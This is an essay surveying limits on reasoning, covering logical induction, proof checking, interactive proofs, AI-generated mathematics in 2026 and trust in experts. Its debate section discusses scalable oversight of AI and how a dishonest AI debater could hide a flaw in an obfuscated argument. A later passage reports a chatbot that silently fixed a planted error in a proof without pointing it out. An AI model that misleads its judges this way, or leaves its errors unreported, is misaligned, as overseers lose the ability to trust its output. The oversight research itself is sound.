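A logically omniscient reasoner would need more than speed. Cherniak pointed out that it would have to decide every question in first-order logic, which is undecidable, so it could not be following an algorithm. Dantas (2016), in *Almost Ideal*, points out that removing the limits on memory and processing doesn't determine how a reasoner reasons, so it could still reason badly.

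### Savage's digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show why probability theory makes Savage's bettor compute a remote digit. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the laws must then be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, they must be just as sure that it isn't. Either way, they can't give a 7 the sensible probability of 10%.

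A common argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. But a bookmaker who knows a particular digit of π can also take money from anyone who gives each possible value a 10% chance. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, only a logically omniscient person is safe from every such bookmaker.

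In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules, under which B has to be at least as probable as A only once the person has discovered that A implies B. Someone may therefore give the 7 a probability of 10% until they compute the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the rules don't settle which probabilities to use before then. Someone who is 99% sure of a 9, for no reason, may not be breaking any rule either.

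In 1983, I. J. Good kept the usual laws of probability by changing what the bettor is uncertain about. In his version, an accomplice knows the digit but doesn't reveal everything they know, so the bettor can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking any law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this "trick changes the subject" from a mathematical truth to a guessing game about it.

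Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane treat a lack of omniscience as a real departure from perfect rationality and measure its size. One natural measure is how much a bookmaker can guarantee that the person loses. The person with the two bets on rain loses 10 cents, and would lose 40 cents if they gave rain 90%. The measure works less well for the digit of π. If the digit is a 7, someone who sells a $1 bet on 7 for 10 cents is certain to lose 90 cents. Someone who sells it for 50 cents on a hunch loses only 50 cents, so the lucky hunch looks more rational on this bet than the sensible estimate of 10%.

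Each of these proposals makes room for uncertainty about mathematics, but none explains why 10% is a better answer than 50%.

### Searching for proofs without end

Logicians call provability *semi-decidable*, because a reasoner that searches through all possible proofs is certain to finish only if the claim has one.

The reasoner could look for a proof of a claim and a proof of its denial at the same time. This would settle any claim that has one or the other, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that some claims have neither.

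The halting argument gives a short proof of Gödel's theorem for a theory whose theorems are all true and whose axioms a program can list. If the theory could prove, for every program, either that it eventually stops or that it never does, then searching for both proofs at once would reveal whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The theory must therefore leave some cases unsettled. These are all programs that never stop, since running a program that does stop is enough to prove that it stops. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser extended Gödel's theorem to every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list.

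The reasoner could add an unsettled claim to its axioms, but it would have no proof that the claim was true. The larger theory would also leave some claims unsettled. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that no mechanical procedure can even sort claims into those a theory proves, those it disproves and those it leaves undecided. Even the logically omniscient reasoner believes neither an unsettled claim nor its denial if its mathematical beliefs are exactly the consequences of such axioms.

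A reasoner that can change its mind can start by classing every claim as unprovable, then reclassify a claim when it finds a proof. Each classification is eventually right and stays right, but the reasoner never knows whether "unprovable" is its final answer. Dantas similarly argues that, for some logics, a finite reasoner can approach ideal rationality only in the limit of endless reasoning.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

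In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting observations. Suppose the householder writes down a 1 for each day the stain grows and a 0 for each day it doesn't. Solomonoff's method gives a weight to every program that would produce the record so far, and the weight halves with each additional bit of length. A program of 100 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 110 bits. To predict the next day, the method compares the total weight of the programs that give a 1 next to the total weight of those that give a 0. If some program generates the sequence, the predictions eventually become almost perfect.

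No computable predictor can do this for every such sequence. For any predictor that is a program, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor each day and outputs a digit the predictor gave at most a 50% chance. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on the resulting sequence, even though a program generates it. Solomonoff's predictor would do well on every sequence a program generates, so it can't be a program.

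A reasoner with unlimited time can approximate Solomonoff's predictor by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that reproduce the observed data. The total never falls, but the reasoner can't tell how much further it will rise, because it can't tell which of the remaining programs will ever reproduce the data.

### Logical induction

A reasoner can be right in the limit by a simple method, such as assuming every claim is unprovable until it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction* so that a reasoner's beliefs would become sensible before it finds proofs.

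The reasoner's beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A separate process proves theorems over time. By day *n*, for example, it might have proved every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

The traders in this market are programs. On day *n*, a trader has time polynomial in *n* to compute how its orders will depend on the prices up to and including that day's. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved by then. A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.

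Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked only the $4.50 it spent on the first nine days. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing. A trader can also profit from claims it knows nothing about. If a share of a claim costs 20 cents and a share of its denial costs 30, buying both costs 50 cents, and one of them must be worth $1.

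A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book, because the market only has to avoid unlimited losses to fast traders. A trader whose program happens to contain one remote digit of π can make a limited profit until the theorem-proving process reaches that digit. To exploit the market, it would need a fast way to keep finding mispriced digits.

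Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run such a market. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a budget so that one trader's losses can't cancel out another's gains. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, whichever sentences are true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

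Without this rule, a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" might have no suitable price. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents, and sold otherwise, would make a profit at any price. With continuous orders, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that fast traders can't tell whether they are above or below it.

### What the criterion guarantees

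Most of the guarantees are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a fast trader could exploit the market. For example, if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. Every price must therefore converge.

The price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of every claim that the axioms refute converges to $0. The price of a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to something in between. If it fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would own more and more shares that might each be worth $1.

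Prices can also reflect patterns long before the proofs are finished. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. The axioms can't prove this in general, but running the program proves it for any given input. If this takes one day for the first input, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on, the tenth proof takes about 2.7 million years. Even so, the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough earlier ones.

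When fast traders can't find a pattern, prices match the overall frequency of true claims. If no fast trader can predict the 2ⁿth digit of π on day *n*, the price of "that digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 50 cents, a trader could sell shares each time and gain an average of 40 cents per share. The earlier replies to Savage lacked this reason for preferring 10%.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. If the proportion of true claims among those assigned a probability of about 80% converges, it converges to about 80%. But it may never converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. Before each block, 50% is the sensible probability. Yet after a block of 1,000 true claims, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and if the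 next 10,000 are false, at least 90% are then false.

A logical inductor can't become certain that a program will never stop if the axioms can't prove it. But it learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable number of steps.

### What logical induction costs

Although each trader runs quickly, the market as a whole is slow. To enforce the traders' budgets, the algorithm checks each trader's losses under every combination of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far. The number of combinations can double with each new sentence, as in Cherniak's truth table. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal".

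They also proved that no program can calculate how long the beliefs will take to become good. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every level below $1, a day after which the price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. A reasoner could then search for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the reasoner eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price converges to less than $1, so it eventually falls below some level after the day calculated for that level. The search would always end, so the reasoner would have a method for recognising every non-theorem, which is impossible.

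Changing the prices on finitely many days also makes no difference to whether a market is a logical inductor. A person who lives to 80 has about 29,000 days, so if one day in the market is a day of life, the criterion allows that person to believe anything for a lifetime. It is therefore a poor standard for judging a real reasoner. Logical induction does show that beliefs about mathematics can be coherent in the long run without logical omniscience.

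People might want a reasoner to approach certainty about a true generalisation as it checks more and more cases. If the axioms can't prove the generalisation, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it stays below 1 even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can approach certainty about every true generalisation and also be coherent in the limit.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a related conflict. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of induction with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could calculate. If a system assigns a probability of 100% to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can even define its probabilities. Such a formula could be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A weaker system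 based on provability has probabilities that arithmetic can define, but a machine still can't calculate them. Logical induction has a similar limitation, since a program can calculate each day's prices but not the limits they approach.

### Refinements since 2016

Logical induction produces beliefs but doesn't make decisions or choose which questions to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to choices. In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed 0.6 or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1.

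Their agent faces an endless series of choices. It considers many fast strategies, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a strategy keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent can keep rejecting it only if repeated tests show that the rewards fall short. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent learns to take a guaranteed payment above 0.5 and to bet on the digit when the payment is lower.

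This is a partial answer to Savage, because it applies only to a long series of bets. Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can give the right odds for a single claim such as Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims that no finite check can settle either way. A market that tested such claims on a larger range of numbers each day could get them wrong, because a claim like "some number is at least as large as every number" is true within every finite range and false overall. The paper proposes a market that, unlike standard prediction markets, does not give traders a reason to bet the price up to their own probability.

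The lack of useful time estimates is harder to fix. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticized logical induction for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. No program can calculate such estimates for all theorems, so useful ones would have to cover narrower kinds of claim. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

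### What computing cannot supply

Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running, but not what it will output. They can work out the output by thinking for long enough if it depends on a digit of π, but if it depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to look at the coin. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to distinguish logical from empirical uncertainty.

Logical induction can handle both mathematical and empirical claims. Some sentences in its market could describe images from a camera, and their prices would then reflect patterns in those images. The reasoner would still need someone to install the camera, and even then, no finite number of observations can verify a claim about every pipe that will ever exist.

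Thinking can still change how much a piece of evidence supports a theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, which made the old observations strong evidence for the new theory. A logically omniscient reasoner would have needed the same observations, but not Einstein's calculation. Similarly, unlimited computing might show the householder that only the bath could cause a stain of a certain shape, but someone would still have to look at the stain.

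## Can a limited reasoner check claims that others have worked out?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A plumber may spend a day tracing a leak and then show the householder the wet joint in a minute. A limited reasoner can therefore use other people's work without repeating it, provided they give evidence the reasoner can check.

Claims with formal proofs are the easiest to check, because every line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker can go through the proof line by line, and the time needed is roughly proportional to its length. Checking a twenty-step proof requires examining only twenty steps, even though finding it may involve searching among 10²⁰ possible chains of steps.

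Mathematicians' written proofs leave out most of these lines. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they produced some 13 million lines of code. A person reading one line a second would need about 150 days without a break, so in practice only a computer can check a proof like this.

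### Truths without short proofs

Easy checking also requires a short proof to exist. A satisfiable formula always has a short certificate, but a certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable has to rule out every assignment, and nobody knows whether a short one always exists. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that there is a proof system with polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP = coNP. Most theorists think the two classes differ. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make the two classes equal.

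In some proof systems, certain claims are known to have no short proof. One such system is *resolution*, whose single rule combines two clauses when one contains a letter and the other contains its negation. For example, "B or R" and "not-B or D" give "R or D". An ordinary CDCL solver, which in effect reasons by resolution, fails on the hotel formula with eleven guests and ten rooms. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof that this formula is contradictory grows exponentially with the number of rooms, so even a helper with unlimited time could not supply a short one.

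A different proof system can remove the difficulty. In 1976 Stephen Cook had found polynomial-length proofs of the same contradiction in a version of resolution that lets the writer define new letters. The new letters describe what happens if the eleventh guest goes home and the hotel closes room ten. Any other guest in room ten moves into the room the eleventh guest left. If nobody shared a room before, nobody shares one now, and ten guests have nine rooms. Repeating the step eventually leaves two guests with one room, so they must share it.

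Adding an axiom can shorten proofs even more. This is Gödel's *speed-up theorem*, which he announced in 1936. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave an argument that explains why it is true. Let A be a claim that a theory of arithmetic can't settle. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a very short proof, whatever B is. Without A, the theory proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from the theory together with not-A, and no program can always tell whether it does. If a program could compute a limit on how much longer proofs become without A, it could check every proof up to that length and find out. So no such limit can be computed, and some theorems with very short proofs from A have no proof without it that anyone could write out. Anyone who accepts the short proof of such a theorem has to take A on trust.

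### Spot checks

A checker who can't read all of an ordinary proof can't reliably verify it by reading a few lines at random. A single false line in 1,000 can ruin the proof, and a checker who samples ten lines will miss it 99% of the time.

The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows how to rewrite a proof so that it can be spot-checked. The rewritten proof is only polynomially longer, and the checker reads a small, fixed number of symbols regardless of its length. A correctly rewritten proof always passes, but if the claim has no proof of the stated length, anything the writer offers fails at least half the time. A false claim therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty independent checks.

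The rewriting works by spreading every error widely. Suppose part of a proof is a list of true-or-false entries. For every possible group of entries, the writer records whether the number of true ones is odd or even. Changing one entry changes exactly half of the records, because half of the groups contain that entry. This code is far too long for real use, since 20 entries need over a million records, so the theorem relies on shorter codes.

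Even with the PCP theorem, the checker must still read the claim, and someone must first find an ordinary formal proof to rewrite. A reader of Computational Complexity suggested that Lean had made the theorem unnecessary for checking proofs. That seems right for proofs that a computer can read from beginning to end. Theorists have used the theorem mainly to show that some problems are hard to approximate, as in Håstad's limit for Max-Cut.

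### Questioning a powerful prover

A checker who can ask questions can verify more claims than a checker who can only read. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who works in polynomial time and can toss coins.

The formula "(B or R) and (not-B or S) and not-S" is true for only one of the eight assignments of true or false to B, R and S. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is true for two. The checker turns the formula into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "B or R" becomes B + R − BR, "not-B or S" becomes 1 − B + BS, and "not-S" becomes 1 − S. The product of the three is 1 if an assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it doesn't, so its sum over all eight assignments is the number that make the formula true.

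In the first round, the checker asks the prover to add up the product over the four combinations of R and S, leaving B as an unknown. The correct answer is 1 − B², which is 1 when B is 0 and 0 when B is 1, for a total of one solution. The dishonest prover needs a total of two, so it has to send something else, such as the constant 1.

The checker can't see directly that this is wrong, so it picks a random whole number from 0 to 999,999, say 5, and substitutes it for B. The prover must now claim a total of 1, when the true total is 1 − 25, or −24. Two different expressions with no power higher than B² agree for at most two values of B, so the prover had at most two chances in a million of going undetected in this round. The checker repeats the step for R and S. Every letter then has a number, so the checker can work out the product without help and see that the prover's claim is false. Over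 all three rounds, the false claim has at most five chances in a million of going undetected.

The checker needs only 138 rounds for Cherniak's 138 propositions. It can even confirm that a formula has no solutions, although nobody knows how to write a short certificate for every such formula.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists call that class PSPACE and write the result as IP = PSPACE. The class includes chess on an n-by-n board, if a rule keeps games to a polynomial length. But an honest prover has to calculate the totals, and the known ways of doing so take exponential time in the worst case. The theorem therefore shows how much a weak checker could learn from a sufficiently powerful prover, though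 such a prover may not exist.

### Two provers who disagree

The checker's job can be simpler if two provers have opposite interests. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The checker asks each of them for the state of the calculation halfway through. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half, and if they don't, it is about the first. After about 20 questions, they disagree about a single step, which the checker can do alone.

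Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied this idea to supervising AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take short turns arguing for different answers, and a person decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They showed that a judge working in polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE if both systems played perfectly.

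"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, which made the judge's task easier than in most real disputes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. People judging the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. These judges also had some reliable evidence, because a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations were in the story.

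In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness in debate. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side knows how to find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the faulty step.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then disputes one of the probabilities, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. An estimator who can't find the flaw in a 100-step argument can give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is only 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion.

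The drawback is that a sound argument of 100 essential steps may fail in the same way, because the prover gains little by showing that a step rated 99% likely should have been rated 100%. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, roughly that true claims have arguments that still hold when many steps are slightly doubted. When this assumption holds, an honest debater needs only about as much computing as the opponent.

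Debate also assumes that the two sides don't share a mistake, since neither would point it out to the judge. Most importantly, every method described so far assumes that the claim can be broken into steps that the checker can judge correctly. Some claims are hard to break down this way. For example, a surveyor who says that an old roof "looks wrong" may be relying on experience with hundreds of earlier roofs and be unable to list the signs.

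### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Even in mathematics, where other people's work should be easiest to check, checking can take a person a very long time. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the open problems OpenAI's model solved in October 2026 came as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If one expert spent a week on each manuscript, reading them all would take nearly 14 years. Checking a proof may take fewer steps than finding it, but a person takes those steps far more slowly than a machine.

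Computers can do much of the checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for new mathematics.

Human readers had a harder time. Gasarch found most of the papers hard to read even for experts (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). He also noticed that one paper misstated an earlier result as rᵏ instead of rᵏ⁻¹, and wondered what else was wrong (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026). He was using a heuristic, since a careless citation is some evidence of careless reasoning. In this case a Lean proof supported the new theorem, so the error hardly mattered.

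On 26 October, OpenAI announced results that included the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Ryan Williams of MIT took on the refutation and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) says the three worked unpaid, and that a team spent ten days rewriting a first version that was "completely unreadable". By 28 November they had issued no report.

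A shorter proof may help more than a careful reading of the long one. Mazor and Pass wrote their short refutation within about a month. John Cook quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore ways to prove the result.

Human reviewers also miss errors. In the 2010s, a serious error in László Babai's fast method for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months, until Harald Helfgott found it and Babai repaired it. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in autumn 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. All were minor, but experts had relied on those papers for years.

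### Does the checked statement say what was meant?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but someone still has to check that this is the theorem the author intended. To illustrate this, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The table restates them in terms of damp rooms.

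| Version | Meaning for a house | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If there are any rooms, one is at least as damp as every room. | True, and what was meant |
| Missing condition | One room is at least as damp as every room. | False if there are no rooms |
| Wrong order | For every room, some room is at least as damp. | True, because each room is as damp as itself |

Lean accepts all three as meaningful statements. People would soon notice the missing condition, because nobody could prove that version. The version with the wrong order is more dangerous, because it is easy to prove but isn't the result anyone wanted.

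A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a false proof, which factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors but did not point out the mistake. They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in Lean uses five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

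The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also had a gap of this kind. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper states, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Novaknown adds that both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers described an ordinary computer. By 6 November, an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, had reported computer checks that closed this gap.

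Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a person could read it. This divides the work sensibly. The computer checks the long proof, and the person checks a brief statement and the definitions it uses. The person's part needs expertise, because a wrong definition can look reasonable, but it takes far less time than reading the proof.

### Why objections are cheap

Most claims that people argue about have no formal proof, and an objection to such a claim often takes much less work to make than to answer. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini joked that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. He hadn't measured the ratio, but there is a good reason for the imbalance. For example, it takes a few seconds to say "The water could be coming from some other pipe," but the householder would have to inspect every pipe to rule that out.

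If someone raises 20 objections in ten minutes and each takes half an hour to answer, answering them all will take ten hours. If the audience counts every unanswered objection against the claim, whoever can produce the most objections will win. But if it ignores unanswered objections, a false claim can survive a good objection.

Checking a random sample doesn't solve this. If only one of the 20 objections is sound, three random checks will miss it 85% of the time, and that one may be enough to defeat the claim. Nobody has rewritten the dispute in the way the PCP theorem shows a proof can be rewritten, so a decisive point can still appear in only one place. The sample does give the householder some idea of how careful the objector is.

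Asking the objector for something specific helps more. A judge can check "The joint behind the bath is wet" by looking, and an objector who has to name the joint can't raise 20 objections so easily. But this rule is unfair to anyone who rightly suspects a fault and can't locate it, like the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. A judge who uses it will sometimes dismiss good objections to save time.

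### Depending on experts

When the householder can't check the steps, they have to trust someone who can. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has that evidence. He added that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with worse beliefs than one who defers.

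Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence for its result. If knowing something requires having the evidence yourself, then none of them knew the result they had published. Hardwig thought we should either accept that people can know things on trust or say that only the group knows them. In a more recent example reported by Novaknown, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the refutation himself but that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

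Deciding whom to trust is harder when experts disagree. Suppose one plumber blames the bath for a leak and another blames the roof. Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between disagreeing experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001).

The householder can listen to the plumbers argue. Much of what they say may be too technical to judge, but the householder can notice if one answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thought this difference could be evidence of competence. It could also reflect practice in arguing, and a plumber who raises weak objections may seem to be winning.

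The householder could also ask more plumbers. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and the bath and the roof were equally likely causes before anyone gave an opinion. If three plumbers independently blame the bath, the probability that they are right is about 98%. If two of them only repeat what the first one said, it is still 80%. Goldman argued that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that each person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. A plumber who follows a colleague but would have noticed a blunder therefore adds some evidence. The householder usually can't tell how much of the agreement is of this kind.

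Licences and qualifications are judgements by other experts, so relying on them means trusting whoever awards them. Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to understand. For example, a plumber who also sells bathrooms has a reason to blame the bath. But that plumber may still be right, and comparing plumbers will not reveal a bias that the whole trade shares.

Goldman put most hope in track records. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. The householder can likewise ask a plumber's earlier customers whether their stains came back.

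Judging experts by their track records requires many clear results, and some experts' claims never produce any. Track records can also mislead when there are many people to choose from. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right. Someone who picks a plumber because of a perfect record therefore needs to know how many other plumbers' records there were.

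## What should a reasoner believe when it cannot check everything?

Even with good experts to consult, the householder will hold many beliefs that nobody has checked, and some of them will conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the householder irrational. Some hold that nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible, so a limited reasoner who thinks well is fully rational. Others hold that consistency is still the standard, and that the householder has a good excuse for failing to meet it.

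### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The argument for a lower standard rests on the principle that "ought implies can", which is widely accepted in moral philosophy. It means that people are obliged to do only what they can do. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency or believe everything that follows from them, so nobody is obliged to do either.

The premise is less secure for beliefs. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, discusses somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which people think that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When someone shows them proof that the limb is theirs, they invent stories about whose it is. They can't believe otherwise, yet their belief seems clearly irrational. A defender of the premise can answer that people with this delusion *can* believe the truth in a looser sense, since they have the concepts they need. But then the argument depends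 on which sense of "can" is right.

Another reply is that a standard can measure performance even if nobody meets it. David Christensen argued in 2004 that we can assess how rational someone's beliefs are without considering that person's abilities. A teacher can mark an exam out of 100 even if no student could answer every question. The marks still show who did better, and nobody deserves blame for missing full marks. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, even argues that our ordinary judgements of rationality give us a compelling reason to think that rationality requires logical omniscience.

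Carr's own account allows both standards. Suppose Kerry's library books are due back at 6 p.m., and at 5:40 she is an hour away. She ought to return them by six, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because only the second takes her location as fixed. Similarly, people ought to have consistent beliefs, but given their limited memory and speed, they ought to do something easier.

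The difficulty is deciding which limits to treat as fixed. We excuse people for having a limited memory but not for overrating their own driving, although both are common and people can reduce both with effort. Carr concludes that any line between the two depends on convention or context, and that only the ideal standard avoids this. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that the fixed limits should be those of a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is one of these features, but forgetting a partner's birthday isn't. This criterion sorts most of Carr's examples correctly, though Thorstad doesn't promise a perfectly sharp line.

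The ideal standard also has problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that physicists who start with a frictionless world add friction later, while many philosophers treat their ideal reasoner as the final result. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues, against Carr, that we have to confirm that results about ideal reasoners also hold in other settings.

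Being unable to check everything seems to matter when we ask whether the householder deserves blame, or what advice to give, but it doesn't make two contradictory beliefs any more likely to both be true.

Thorstad therefore puts more weight on how people inquire than on what they end up believing. To find out how quickly someone should change their mind after getting new evidence, it is natural to ask how they should think about the evidence and then see how long that takes. Simon held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If the same holds for beliefs, even inconsistent ones can be rational. Thorstad takes a more modest view and judges the thinking and the beliefs separately. The householder's beliefs might then be irrational even though only a wasteful inquiry would have corrected them.

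### How much consistency is enough?

Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* explains Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality, under which people see the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant contradictions. They reliably make easy inferences when they need to, but are less likely to make hard ones. Someone who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs need not believe that it holds 156 eggs, and buying a calculator makes sense only for people who can miss such consequences.

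The theory has to explain which consequences are direct. If people had to believe every direct consequence of their beliefs, they would also have to believe the direct consequences of those consequences, and so on. Since long proofs consist of easy steps, the lower standard could turn back into logical omniscience. Hoek avoids this by counting only inferences that take no effort, such as the one from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped". Even a thousand of these take no effort, whereas steps that each take a little add up to a lot of work. This leaves open how many of the inferences that do take effort a rational person should make.

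In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel (2019) treats rationality as a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel contrasts trying to get a dream job, where coming second brings no benefit, with learning a language, where every improvement helps. She argues that becoming more rational is like learning a language. If two people know that an event has a 50% chance, someone who is 49% confident it will happen is closer to the ideal than someone who is 10% confident, although both are wrong.

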